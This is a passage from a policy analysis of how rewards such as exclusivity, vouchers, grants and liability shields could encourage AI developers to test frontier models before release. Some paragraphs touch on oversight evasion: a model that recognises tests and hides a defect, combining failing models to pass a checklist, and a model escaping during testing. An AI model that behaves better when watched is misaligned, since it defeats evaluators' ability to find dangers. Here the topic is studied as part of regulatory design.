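| US drug with a new active ingredient | It may apply after five years, or four if it challenges a patent | Nothing |
| US pesticide with a new active ingredient | Ten years after registration, or sooner with permission | An agreed or arbitrated sum until year 15 from submission, then nothing |
| EU chemical | Immediately | A share of the cost until year 12 from submission, then nothing |

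The European model suits AI better, because a frontier model could be obsolete long before a ten-year period of exclusive use ended. Suppose a developer spends $30 million creating a reliable test for a new kind of hacking ability, and four competitors use it. If the five companies split the cost equally, each pays $6 million and the developer gets $24 million back. The payment depends on the cost of the test, not on model sales, so it creates little rent.

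Pesticide companies and chemical manufacturers share results because they sell the same substance. AI developers would share the test and what they had learned from it, then each run the test on their own models. A regulator would probably have to require the test, because competitors might otherwise choose a worse one to save $6 million. Cost sharing also would not compensate developers for sales lost while a model waits for release.

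The pesticide law also lets a company earn up to three extra years of exclusive use by registering its product for minor uses, such as small crops, with one year granted for every three uses. The agency can shorten or end the extension if the company later drops those uses or does not market the product for them. American pediatric exclusivity has no such condition, so a company keeps its six months whatever it does for children afterwards.

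### Reserved access to customers

Congress could instead reserve government contracts for developers that had completed the required tests. If every tested model qualified, the rule would work more like a purchasing standard than an exclusive right, because a competitor could compete for contracts by testing its own model. If only the first developer to finish testing qualified, agencies would depend on a single supplier.

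A government contract can last for years and cover several generations of a company's models, so it would keep its value after one model's short commercial life ended. But the reward would mean little to a developer that does not want government work. Officials might also hesitate to fail a model that their colleagues were waiting to use.

Congress could extend the reservation to hospitals, banks or power companies. A broader reservation would be worth more to developers, but those customers would lose access to cheaper models even for tasks where dangerous abilities hardly matter, such as summarizing letters.

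### Deciding what counts as the same model

Congress would have to define the product covered by whichever right it chose. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval works partly because a molecule is an identifiable unit. Thousands of patients take the same molecule, so the FDA can combine their experience to learn about its risks.

Suppose a developer tests and releases a model, then updates its weights. A customer later fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on the customer's own data. Another company then connects it to software tools that let it act on computer networks. Carpenter and Ezell point out that fine-tuning and added tools can each change how dangerous a system is. The tools do so without changing the weights. A separately trained model with nearly the same design and data poses the opposite problem, because a regulator might not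 consider it new.

A developer would want an updated model to count as the old one under the testing rules, so that it need not repeat the tests, but as a new one under the exclusivity rules, so that it gets a fresh period of protection. The law should therefore use one definition for both purposes, so that no version earns new protection without new tests. Developers could still split a model into many versions to collect more rewards, but they would have to pay to test each one.

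A digital fingerprint can prove that two sets of weights are identical, but even a tiny change to the weights produces a different fingerprint. An examiner would need to compare the weights or inspect training records to show that one model descends from another. This is harder than checking a generic drug, because its maker tells the FDA which drug it copied.

Open weights make control harder still because anyone can download and alter them. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the companies deploying open-weight models often lack the expertise and information to test them properly. A developer that lets everyone copy its model also gets no benefit from a right against copying, so exclusivity would favor closed models. Some safety advocates would welcome that, but many researchers and small companies would not.

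Carpenter and Ezell think these problems could be solved. They expect regulators to learn from weaker rules and better tests before attempting full approval regulation. Learning first matters even more for exclusivity, because a bad definition would also determine who may compete.

### A narrow right against copying

The most workable right would cover copies of a model but not independently trained models. A developer would qualify by finishing the required tests and sharing its safety findings with evaluators and competitors. For a fixed period after release, nobody else could sell a model in the United States that used the protected weights without permission, or that was trained substantially on the protected model's answers in violation of the owner's terms. An accused company could show its training records to a neutral examiner. Researchers could still distil the model to study it,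 but not sell the result. The right would apply to both American and foreign companies.

The word "substantially" would cause arguments, because the internet now contains a lot of text written by AI models and a developer could train on a competitor's answers without meaning to. The law would need a threshold based on deliberate collection, and examiners who could recognize it.

The value of the right depends on how soon copies would otherwise appear. In the earlier example, a model's profit halves every six months and its developer discounts future profit at 10 percent a year. Under these assumptions, a 30-day testing delay costs the developer 11.5 percent of the model's total value. If the right delays copies that would otherwise have arrived six months after release by three months, it preserves at most 15 percent of that value, which is more than the testing delay costs. If the copies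 would have arrived after a year, the same three months preserve at most 7 percent, which is less than the testing delay costs. The 15 and 7 percent figures assume that copies would have taken all the remaining profit.

Small developers would feel the effects most, since distillation lets them build useful models cheaply. In the Cournot example, if three companies sell distilled models alongside the five leaders and all eight models are equally good, the markup is a ninth of the gap between the most any buyer would pay and the cost of providing the service. Removing the three raises the markup to a sixth of that gap, a 50% increase. Distilled models are often weaker than the originals, so the true effect would probably be smaller, but customers who want the cheapest adequate model would notice it.

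Sokhansanj objects to broad rights of this kind because frontier developers have themselves learned from open-source software, published research and their users' data. Letting them stop others from learning the same way would concentrate the industry further. A short exclusivity period that covered only sales would answer part of his objection, though a start-up may not survive even a short wait.

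Regulators may be tempted to accept a more concentrated industry. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may be easier with a few large firms, because officials can watch them and the firms can afford to comply. They add that nobody has proved this. But a government that depended on two or three developers would find it harder to block one of their models.

The competition that matters most to a delayed developer is a rival releasing a better model that it trained itself. The narrow right only bans copying, so it would not help the developer win back sales lost to that model.

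## Whether a reward would make AI testing more thorough

Paying a developer for lost sales doesn't by itself make it test more carefully. Suppose a developer has finished the tests the law requires and could run one more, which would take 20 days and cost $5 million. Each day of delay costs the developer $10 million in profit, so the total cost is $205 million. The test has a 5 percent chance of finding a serious defect, which the developer could then fix cheaply. If the defect isn't found, it will do $10 billion of damage after release, including $1 billion to the developer through lost customers, repairs and lawsuits.

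The test is worth $50 million to the developer (5 percent of $1 billion), so the developer skips it. The test is worth $500 million to society. Society's cost of waiting may differ from the developer's, since competitors pick up some of the lost sales and customers go without a better model. But the test is worth running unless each day of waiting costs society more than about $25 million.

Delay accounts for nearly all of the developer's cost, and there is some evidence that it affects real decisions. *Certified Safe* cites a July 2024 Washington Post report that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to speed through testing to meet a launch date.

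In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) gives another reason a developer might do too little safety work. He models one developer that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The developer's safety work helps all the agencies, but the developer bargains with each over the price and captures only part of the benefit, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry.

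In this model, a developer with more bargaining power invests at least as much in safety, and sometimes more. Exclusivity would increase a developer's bargaining power, so the model offers some support for it. However, Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that losses from accidents fall on customers. A travel agency will pay extra for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass it, but it has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon.

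### Flat, daily and outcome-based rewards

A flat reward pays the same amount to every developer that completes a set of tests, which can persuade developers to join a voluntary scheme. If the basic tests cost a developer $55 million, including delay, and are worth $20 million to it, a $40 million reward is enough to make them worthwhile. But the developer gets the $40 million whether or not it also runs the 20-day test, which still costs $205 million and is worth $50 million to it. The reward might change that decision for a small company that is short of cash, but not for one that has the money and has decided the test isn't worth it.

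If only models with clean results qualify, a flat reward can make testing worse. Suppose finding a defect would permanently cost a developer a $1 billion reward. A 5 percent chance of that loss is an expected cost of $50 million, which cancels the developer's whole incentive to look for the defect.

A daily reward pays the developer for each day of testing. The developer runs the 20-day test if the reward covers the remaining $155 million, which takes at least $7.75 million a day. Above $10.25 million a day, the reward more than covers the full $205 million, so the developer would profit even from a test with no chance of finding anything. At $11 million a day, such a test would earn the developer $15 million if it ran for 20 days and $85 million if it ran for 90.

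The range between those two rates is narrow, and it shifts with the cost of delay. A developer that loses only $7 million a day needs $4.75 million to run the useful test, and useless tests become profitable for it above $7.25 million. If a regulator paid everyone $7.75 million, the least that would get the first developer to run the useful test, this second developer would profit from running useless ones. A company that already has more customers than it can serve, as OpenAI did in September, loses little by waiting and would be especially tempted to run useless tests.

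If the regulator knows how much each day of delay costs a developer, it should set the reward for each day of testing below that cost. If a day of delay costs $10 million and the reward is $8 million, the developer still gains $2 million from each day it saves, so it prefers a quick test to a slow one that is equally good.

If the reward is exclusivity, the regulator also has to convert its dollar value into days of protection. In the earlier example, a model's profit halves every six months and its protection ends after a year. If the model earns $10 million a day at launch, about 80 extra days of exclusivity are worth $155 million at that point. If profit halves every 2.6 months, no amount of extra exclusivity is worth that much.

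An outcome-based reward depends on what the tests reveal. A payment of $3.1 billion for finding the defect would be worth $155 million on average, just enough to get the developer to run the test. This has the same average cost as the lowest daily reward that works, but the developer earns nothing for a useless test. But a developer could collect billions by leaving a defect in its model and then discovering it. Even an honest developer would earn more from a badly built model than from a good one.

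A regulator could instead grant the reward at release and withdraw it if a serious defect appears later that a careful test would have found. The developer would then have a reason to run the test. With a 5 percent chance of a defect, the developer would need $3.1 billion at stake for the test to be worthwhile, which may be more than a short period of exclusivity is worth. Withdrawal also becomes a weaker threat as the exclusivity runs out, and some defects may not appear until after it ends.

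### Who pays for the reward

A legislature may find exclusivity attractive because it requires no public spending. Customers pay higher prices instead, and competitors lose sales. Some customers stop buying at the higher price, so buyers usually lose more in total than the developer gains. Many people who never use the model also benefit if it is safer.

A general reward also goes to developers that would have tested anyway. Suppose five developers each receive exclusivity worth $155 million, and only one would have skipped the test without the reward. The reward costs buyers and competitors at least $775 million in total and leads to one additional test, which prevents $500 million of harm on average. Most of the $775 million is a transfer to the developers, not wasted resources, but a legislator would have trouble defending it as a way to buy safety.

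### How developers might game a reward

No government has offered AI developers exclusivity for testing, so there is no direct evidence of how they would exploit it. The indirect evidence comes from other industries and from theory, and it is stronger for some tactics than others.

A developer that earned exclusivity for each day of testing could prolong its tests by running them one after another instead of together. Drug law does little to police slow trials, as the handful of petitions challenging companies' diligence shows. But a drug company has little reason to drag out its trials, because each extra day earns it at most half a day of protection, years later. The drug record is therefore a poor guide to what would happen under a more generous rate.

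Developers who choose and pay their own evaluators may favour lenient ones. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) expect AI companies to pay more to evaluators who are likely to judge them favourably, though they offer no data. But they also say that a company may want a respected evaluator in order to win its customers' trust.

A reward for each tested version could lead developers to split a model into many versions. Suppose a developer receives a flat $40 million for each version tested, and testing another version alongside the first adds $5 million in costs and no delay. Ten nearly identical versions would bring in $400 million for $50 million of testing. The closest precedent is drug companies' new formulations, which suggest that companies do respond to rewards for small changes. Paying only once for each substantially new model would help, if regulators could define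 "substantially new."

The makers of the four cancer drugs described earlier earned their pediatric exclusivity more than 11 years after approval, when the extra months were about to become valuable. An AI developer paid for each day of testing would instead have an incentive to start the clock early. If it opened the official testing period 30 days before the model was ready to sell, it would collect $240 million for those days, at $8 million a day, without losing any sales. The regulator could prevent this by starting the clock only when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the finished weights.

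A developer could also cheat. *Certified Safe* warns that a company might report false test results or deploy a different model from the one the regulator approved. Both are possible without a reward, but a reward would make them more profitable.

#### Long tests and good tests

Even an honest developer can spend 20 days on a test that reveals very little. The developer might ask the model thousands of similar questions, or use evaluators who don't know how to draw out a hidden ability. The number of days is a convenient basis for a reward because it is easy to verify, but it is a poor measure of how much the test revealed.

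The problem gets worse if a model can recognize a test and behave better during it. Suppose the model in the example hides the defect four times out of five. The chance of finding it falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the test's value to society falls from $500 million to $100 million. If waiting costs society as much as it costs the developer, the test is no longer worth running. The developer now needs $9.75 million a day to run it, which is close to the rate at which developers would profit from running useless tests.

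Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests this way for years, using software that recognized a test and cut pollution during it. Longer tests of the same kind would not have exposed them. A regulator that wants thorough AI testing would do better to reward developers for testing in scenarios that closely resemble real use, or for giving access to the model's internal workings, than for testing longer.

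#### Passing a checklist with two unsafe models

A developer may also be able to combine models that fail a test into a service that passes. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies when a regulator can design rules that keep unsafe products out of the market without driving away safe ones. It assumes the regulator sees only a limited sample of a model's behaviour and that developers act rationally.

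Suppose the regulator allows harmful answers to at most 6 percent of hacking questions and 6 percent of biology questions. Model A gives harmful answers to 10 percent of the hacking questions and none of the biology questions, while model B does the reverse, so each fails one test. If the developer sends each question to A or B at random, the service gives harmful answers to 5 percent of the questions in each subject and passes both tests, though neither model has become safer.

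Singh and colleagues prove that a rule can separate the two groups perfectly only if every random mixture of failing models also fails. The set of failing results must also be closed, a technical condition about borderline cases. A checklist usually violates the mixture requirement, even if each test on it would work alone. If the regulator tightened the rule to exclude all such mixtures, it would also reject an ordinary model that gave harmful answers to 5 percent of the questions in each subject. It could instead limit the average across subjects to 4 percent, which would exclude both A and B but admit a model with 8 percent in one subject and none in the other.

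Their approach also shows why a reward for passing can be too large. In one version, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on its test results. Suppose the fee is $100 million, and a safe model passes 90 percent of the time and an unsafe one 50 percent. If a pass is worth $150 million, a safe model's developer expects $135 million and enters, while an unsafe model's developer expects $75 million and stays out. If a pass is worth $250 million, the unsafe model's developer expects $125 million and enters too.

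This works only if developers already know how safe their models are. Frontier developers often run tests because they don't know. A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe will pay the fee and enter, so the regulator will have to rely on the test itself to stop it.

### Paying the evaluators

The reward could go to the people who run the tests. Bova and colleagues model a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators, which the government licenses and pays. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection methods. The companies see its choice and then decide whether to develop their AI safely.

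In the main example, a careful regulator detects unsafe behaviour 60 percent of the time, and a careless one never detects it. Before any government payment, the careful regulator earns one unit less than the careless one. The government payment is 1.2 units. The table shows what each kind of regulator earns from companies that behave safely only when a careful regulator is watching.

| Government payment | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
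|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
| The same payment to all | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Paid only for catching unsafe behaviour | −1 | 0 |
| Paid to all, but withdrawn for missing unsafe behaviour | 0.2 | 0 |

Under a flat payment, a careless regulator still earns one unit more than a careful one, so the payment makes regulators better off without making them more careful. A bounty for catching unsafe companies also fails, because companies behave safely in front of a careful regulator, which then catches nobody and earns no bounty. Regulators stop investing in careful oversight, and companies go back to neglecting safety. Bova and colleagues compare such complacent regulators with credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007–8, when new risks went largely unnoticed. They add that a bounty could tempt regulators to exaggerate or invent problems.

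Only the payment that the government can withdraw makes careful work the better choice for regulators. It rewards them for keeping companies safe even when there is nothing to catch. In the simulations, some regulators still become careless again, and too large a payment leads to overregulation of low-risk technology.

The result depends on the government discovering the failures that regulators missed. If it discovered only half of them, a careless regulator would keep 0.6 units on average, compared with 0.2 for a careful one. The payment would have to exceed 2 units for the careful regulator to keep more. A government that knew enough to withdraw payments reliably might be able to do much of the testing itself.

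*Certified Safe* gives two reasons to doubt that such a market would work for frontier AI. A few developers releasing a few models a year may not generate enough work for competing private regulators, and developers would have to trust small firms with extremely valuable models. The same payment rule could still be useful with a few approved evaluators, or just one. It would address the quality of testing directly and cost far less than paying developers for delay. In the 20-day example, the test itself costs only $5 million.

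### Rewards and punishments in a race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards with punishments in a model of two developers racing for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions or skips them, and skipping makes it *s* times as fast. If a developer wins without precautions, it may suffer a disaster that destroys everything it has gained. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy has been more successful.

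Let *p* be the probability of disaster. Developers tend to skip precautions, although they would do better on average if everyone took them, when

1 − 1/*s* < *p* < 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, developers in the model skip precautions that would be worth taking when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, in the model, the extra speed is worth the risk. Above 78 percent, developers take precautions without any incentive.

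Han and colleagues then let a safe developer reward another safe developer by giving up some of its own speed to make the other faster. If the recipient gains half a unit more speed than the giver loses, developers that give rewards can displace unsafe ones once the risk is above 67 percent, instead of 78. But a safe developer does better by accepting such help and giving none, so few developers keep offering it. Punishment, which slows down an unsafe competitor, reduces unsafe behaviour under a wider range of conditions, but it can also discourage risk-taking where the risk is low and speed is valuable.

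Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is. This is a reasonable argument for rewarding AI testing, since experts disagree widely about the risks. But the rewards in their model are favours between competitors, such as sharing knowledge or staff, and customers don't pay for them. The model also assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. When a defect could mostly harm outsiders, as in the 20-day example, excessive caution is a smaller concern and the case for penalties is stronger.

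#### A prize for the first to pass

Exclusivity can also make developers hurry if the first to pass gets more of it. Suppose the first to pass wins exclusivity worth $1 billion, and each additional day of testing lowers a developer's chance of being first by one percentage point. The 20-day test would then cost the developer another $200 million in expected winnings. The daily reward needed to persuade the developer to run it would rise from $7.75 million to $17.75 million.

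Gan makes a broader calculation by modeling three labs racing for commercial leadership. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win this prize, and exclusivity for the first lab to pass testing would add to it. The table shows what happens as the prize grows as a share of the industry's final value, with everything else unchanged.

| Prize as a share of industry value | Computing power spent on making AI more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
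|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 95% | 81% |

If arriving early gave the labs no advantage in winning the prize, they would spend only 0.33 percent of their computing power on this research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12 percent. These figures are illustrative, but the direction of the results is more reliable, since a larger prize for arriving early gives each lab more reason to hurry.

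In the same model, an equal reward for every lab could slow the race. Each lab also has a stake of its own, which it would keep if it lost the race but not if there were a catastrophe. In the baseline, a lab will accept a month's delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative danger by at least 8.3 percentage points. If a reward doubled every lab's own stake and left the prize unchanged, Gan's formula would lower that threshold to about 5.8 points, so the labs would accept delays that they now refuse.

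A short right against copying is unlikely to double the value of a leading AI company. Exclusivity is also hard to make equally valuable to every developer, since there is more profit to protect on an early model than on one released after several competitors. Still, the result supports giving every developer that passes the same period of exclusivity, with no bonus for passing first.

Labs can also undo some of the benefit of better testing by racing faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept the same pace. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Safety effort in the model doesn't include a test that delays release, so the size of this effect may not carry over to pre-release testing.

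### Whether control of market entry is incentive enough

A developer that cannot sell its model without approval already has a strong reason to test it. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls control over market entry the FDA's "big stick". It argues that companies are most willing to comply before approval, and that the agency's power falls sharply once a product is on sale. Large technology companies can treat a fine as an ordinary business expense, but not a ban on sales. Drug testing supports this view, since companies need adult trials to win approval but may finish pediatric studies afterward, and those studies have run late.

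*Certified Safe*, drawing on Carpenter and Ezell, similarly argues that a regulator will usually demand more evidence of safety than a company would demand of itself, so the company tests more to get its product approved. On this view, the right to sell the product is already a reward for testing, and exclusivity would be a second one.

In the 20-day example, suppose a rejected model stays off the market for another 60 days, which costs the developer $600 million. The developer will run the extra test if skipping it raises the chance of rejection by at least 26 percentage points. The regulator doesn't have to pay anything, but it has to be able to recognize weak evidence and be willing to reject a model because of it.

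A compulsory waiting period can also reduce the extra delay that testing causes. If every new model must wait 90 days anyway, a 20-day test that fits into that period causes no further delay. If the test costs the developer $5 million and is worth $50 million to it, the developer has a reason to run it without any reward. Developers had some reason to study safety even before governments considered such rules. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists reputation, expected regulation and the chance of making products more useful. Yet in its sample of 80 safety papers from three leading companies, published between January 2022 and July 2024, only nine were about safety evaluations. Companies can run tests without publishing papers, so this is weak evidence of how much testing they did.

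The approval gate also has weaknesses. The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style review suits particular uses of AI better than the general-purpose models behind them, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a general-purpose model might cause. It also warns that companies gain influence over the FDA because industry fees pay for part of its reviews. *Certified Safe* calls the added time and cost a "deep challenge" in a field where no lead lasts longer than a year. It expects reviews to get faster with experience, noting that the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But even an 11-month review could take up most of a frontier model's commercial life.

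These weaknesses are mostly reasons to improve the regulator, and exclusivity for developers would not fix them. Officials who can't tell a good test from a bad one can't reward the good one. If reviews are too slow, compensating developers for the wait makes the delay easier for them to tolerate and may reduce the pressure on the agency to work faster.

The stronger argument for a reward is that it could encourage tests the regulator doesn't know to require. A developer understands its own model better than any official and may suspect a problem that no standard test covers. If investigating it would take 20 days beyond the compulsory wait, the delay would again cost the developer $205 million for a test worth $50 million to it. A regulator could offer a daily reward only for the extra days, at a rate below the developer's cost of delay. The regulator would approve the test and its length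 in advance, as the FDA does with a written request, and grant the reward whether or not the developer found anything.

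## Other ways to offset the cost of testing

Exclusivity is one way to offset a developer's testing costs. The government could also review models faster, pay for the tests, protect developers from lawsuits, override state laws, or let competitors share the work. These offsets differ in who pays, whether developers earn more for better tests, how companies could game them, and whether they still help when a product is out of date within a year.

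| Offset | Who pays | Does a better test earn more? | Main way to game it | Value for a short-lived product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster review | Developers, through fees | No | Overloading reviewers before a deadline | High |
| Voucher for faster review of another product | The voucher's buyer, and the agency in staff time | No | Claiming it for work already done | High, but it may shorten testing |
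| Public funding | Taxpayers | Yes, if the funder checks quality | Billing for tests the company would have run anyway | Covers the tests but rarely the lost sales |
| Protection from lawsuits | Victims of misuse | Only up to the certifier's standard | Choosing a lenient certifier | High |
| Override of state laws | People who lose state protections | No | Weakening the federal tests afterwards | High |
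| Permission to test jointly | Developers, and customers if competition weakens | Partly | Exchanging prices or release dates | Saves money but little time |
| Common waiting period, no compensation | Developers a little, and users who wait | No | Submitting an unfinished model | High |

### Review fees and deadlines

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs, and the agency accepted review deadlines in return. The fees pay for more reviewers. The FDA now aims to finish a standard review in 10 months and a priority review in six. It gives priority mainly to drugs that would treat a serious condition much better than existing drugs do. If the agency misses a deadline, the company still has to wait for a decision.

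Fees and deadlines probably explain much of the fall in review times since 1980, although they began only in 1992.

Review deadlines may make drug approvals less safe. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They estimated that the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the first group. Few drugs are withdrawn for safety reasons, so the 95 percent confidence interval was very wide, from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials also disputed the data. The obvious explanation is that reviewers rushed to meet the deadline, but the applications that take that long may also be the more difficult ones.

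A faster review gives an AI developer more time at the start of a model's commercial life, when each day is worth the most. If a model earns $10 million a day at launch and its profit halves every six months, a day of exclusivity added a year later is worth at most $2.5 million. The fees would be small by comparison. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year and together fund a regulator's $100 million budget, the least that Sexton wants for CAISI. Each review would cost $5 million, which the developer would recover if the money shortened the wait by half a day.

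Congress would have to decide what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. If the model could then go on sale automatically, as new drugs could before 1962, a developer might gain by overwhelming evaluators with data late in the review. But a deadline with no consequence for missing it would have little effect. A reasonable compromise would let the regulator extend a review once, for a fixed period, after publishing its reasons.

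### Priority review vouchers

Congress has also used faster review as a reward. A company that wins approval for a drug against a tropical disease, a rare childhood disease or a threat such as a biological weapon can receive a priority review voucher. The voucher entitles its holder to priority review of another drug, even one that would not otherwise qualify. The company can use the voucher or sell it. Companies have used vouchers they won or bought for drugs against HIV, type 2 diabetes and arthritis.

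The Government Accountability Office's *FDA's Priority Review Voucher Programs* (2020) reports that the FDA had awarded 31 vouchers by September 2019. Companies had sold 17 of them, and the known prices ranged from about $67 million to $350 million. Vouchers are still valuable. Denali recently sold one for $195 million, according to RTTNews' *Denali Monetizes FDA Voucher For $195M*, and Egetis Therapeutics agreed to sell a voucher that it received on September 28, 2026 for $190 million.

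That is a lot to pay for about four months. For most drugs with an extended patent, a faster review starts the protected period four months earlier but doesn't lengthen it, because patent term restoration already gives back all of the review time. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the earlier start is worth a little over 3 percent of the drug's protected profits, or roughly $165 million if those profits are worth $5 billion. Reaching the market before a competitor can be worth much more, and three companies told GAO they might use a voucher to do that.

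#### Whether vouchers led to more drugs

The best evidence on childhood diseases comes from *Impact Of The Priority Review Voucher Program On Drug Development* (Hwang, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019). It compares drugs for rare childhood diseases, which can earn vouchers, with drugs for rare adult diseases, which cannot. The programme made no visible difference to how many childhood drugs started or completed trials, but more of them moved from the first phase of trials to the second after the programme began. The childhood drugs also went through every phase faster than the adult ones, but that alone doesn't show that vouchers were the cause.

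GAO found two other studies that drew conclusions about the vouchers' effect. In 2017 Jain and colleagues found no increase in the number of tropical disease drugs entering trials, though they did not examine whether vouchers helped drugs already in trials. In 2018 Sinha and colleagues looked at 26 drugs and vaccines in trials against biological, chemical and similar threats. All but one already had public support, such as money from the Defense Department, so a voucher could add little.

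Drug companies were more positive. All seven that GAO contacted said vouchers had influenced their decisions, although only one called them pivotal. The companies had an interest in keeping the programme, but the money may matter to small organizations. One small non-profit relied entirely on selling its voucher to get its drug to patients.

Some companies also earn vouchers for little new work. A company can earn one for a drug already on sale abroad, and it has no duty to make the drug affordable. On this evidence, vouchers may help a promising drug through the early stages, but they have not clearly brought more drugs into development.

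The FDA never liked priority review vouchers and called for an end to them in 2016, as Brennan (2016) reported in *FDA Calls for End to Priority Review Vouchers*. A company has to give only 90 days' notice before using a voucher, so the agency may not have the right specialists free. Companies paid almost $44 million in extra fees for the first 16 vouchers they used, but the FDA does not track whether this covers its costs. Vouchers accounted for less than 1 percent of its reviews, so the strain probably fell on particular teams.

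Congress nevertheless revived the programme for childhood diseases in February 2026 and extended it to September 2029. By then the FDA had awarded 63 vouchers under it for 47 diseases, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA's rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill*. The same law requires GAO to study the programme's effectiveness again, as Akin's *Congress Rallies to Extend Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program* explains.

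#### The national priority vouchers

In 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, started a separate voucher pilot that promised reviews in one to two months. Each voucher applied to a particular drug, and companies could not sell these vouchers. Officials chose drugs that fitted five national priorities, and a multidisciplinary council reviewed them.

The FDA awarded 22 of these vouchers but none after Makary left in May 2026, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). The health department says the pilot continues, but *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reports that the agency has quietly shelved it. Experts had repeatedly questioned how officials chose the winners (Barrie, 2026, *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice*). Peter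 Stein, a former head of the FDA's new drugs office, thought the timeline was almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS, *DIA*).

AI policy could run into the same problems as the pilot. If officials can choose which developer gets a two-month head start, companies will compete for their favour, and a change of leadership can end the reward before developers have planned around it.

#### An AI voucher

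A transferable voucher does have one advantage for AI, which is that it could reward a laboratory with no profitable model of its own. A small laboratory that discovered an important safety problem could earn a voucher and sell it to a developer whose next model was worth billions.

But drug companies have finished their main trials when the FDA's review begins, so a faster review doesn't change the evidence required. Evaluators would still be testing an AI model during its compulsory wait, so a voucher that cut the wait from 90 days to 30 would reward tests of one model by allowing fewer tests of another. It would also give the holder a 60-day lead over every rival that still had to wait. There might also be few buyers for the voucher, since there are only a handful of leading developers.

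### Public money for tests

A government can pay for a test directly and avoid the overpayment that comes with exclusivity. In the study of 54 pediatric drugs described earlier, the typical company earned back several times what its trials cost. If the government had funded those trials, taxpayers would have covered their cost, but buyers would have been spared most of what the companies earned beyond it.

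The funder can also decide what to test and require a good comparison group. Under American exclusivity law, these terms are negotiated for each written request. A grant doesn't discourage a developer from finding a defect, because it pays whatever the result.

For AI, public money could pay for government evaluators, grants to independent ones, or computing power. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the House draft by Obernolte and Trahan would write CAISI into law and have the commerce secretary choose a director to oversee evaluations. Experienced testers would be easier to keep in a permanent office, provided Congress also paid for them.

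Computing power is fairly cheap to provide. If an evaluator needs 2,000 AI chips for 20 days at $3 per chip per hour, the bill is $2.9 million. An outside laboratory might be unable to afford that, especially if it has to repeat the test on several models. But in the earlier example of a 20-day test, nearly all of the developer's cost came from the delay, so free computing power would hardly change its decision.

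The government could pay for the delay as well. Persuading that developer to run the test would take at least $155 million, which is less than the harm the test would prevent on average. Cash would be better than exclusivity in that it wouldn't keep competitors out. But few legislators would want to give $155 million to one of the richest companies in the world, and they would have to trust the company's estimate of its own losses.

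Grants for ordinary tests may also fund work that developers had already planned, freeing their own money for something else. Tax credits give companies a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety testing. Public money is therefore most useful where these problems are smallest, as with independent evaluators and new test methods. Every developer can use a good new method, so none has much reason to pay for it alone, just as no drug company would have paid for the Framingham study.

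### Protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes rewarding developers with legal protection. The government would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Joining would be voluntary, and a certified developer would be protected from civil suits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models, such as fraud or a cyberattack.

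A developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose the protection. Developers would also remain liable for their own use of a model, for instance if it escaped during testing and began defrauding people. The certifiers would audit each developer every year. The government could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every company it had certified.

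Ball argues that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and that AI developers are in a similar position. The comparison is only partly convincing, because telephone companies don't supply the fraudster's words, while an AI model may write the fraudulent messages itself. Telephone companies can block some suspected scam calls, but an AI developer can also train its model to refuse many requests for fraudulent messages and test whether the training worked.

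Protection from lawsuits over a model's misuse works well as a reward for short-lived products, because victims can sue long after the model has stopped earning money. It also costs the government almost nothing. The victims bear the cost, since the person who misused the model often has too little money to compensate them.

The main objection is that the threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to be careful. In the 20-day example, an undetected defect would cost the developer $1 billion. Suppose $400 million of this would go to victims of misuse. With protection from their suits, the developer would stand to lose only $600 million, and the test would be worth $30 million to it instead of $50 million. This doesn't matter if the certifier requires the test, because the developer has to run it to keep its certificate. But the developer has less reason to run tests that the certifier hasn't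 thought of.

A demanding certifier might also lose its customers. The 20-day test costs this developer $155 million more than the developer gains from it, so the developer would choose a certifier that required the test only if the rest of the legal protection were worth at least that much. The protection is also worth most to the developer whose model is most likely to cause harm. If the chance of the defect were 10 percent instead of 5, the average value of the protection against this one risk would rise from $20 million to $40 million.

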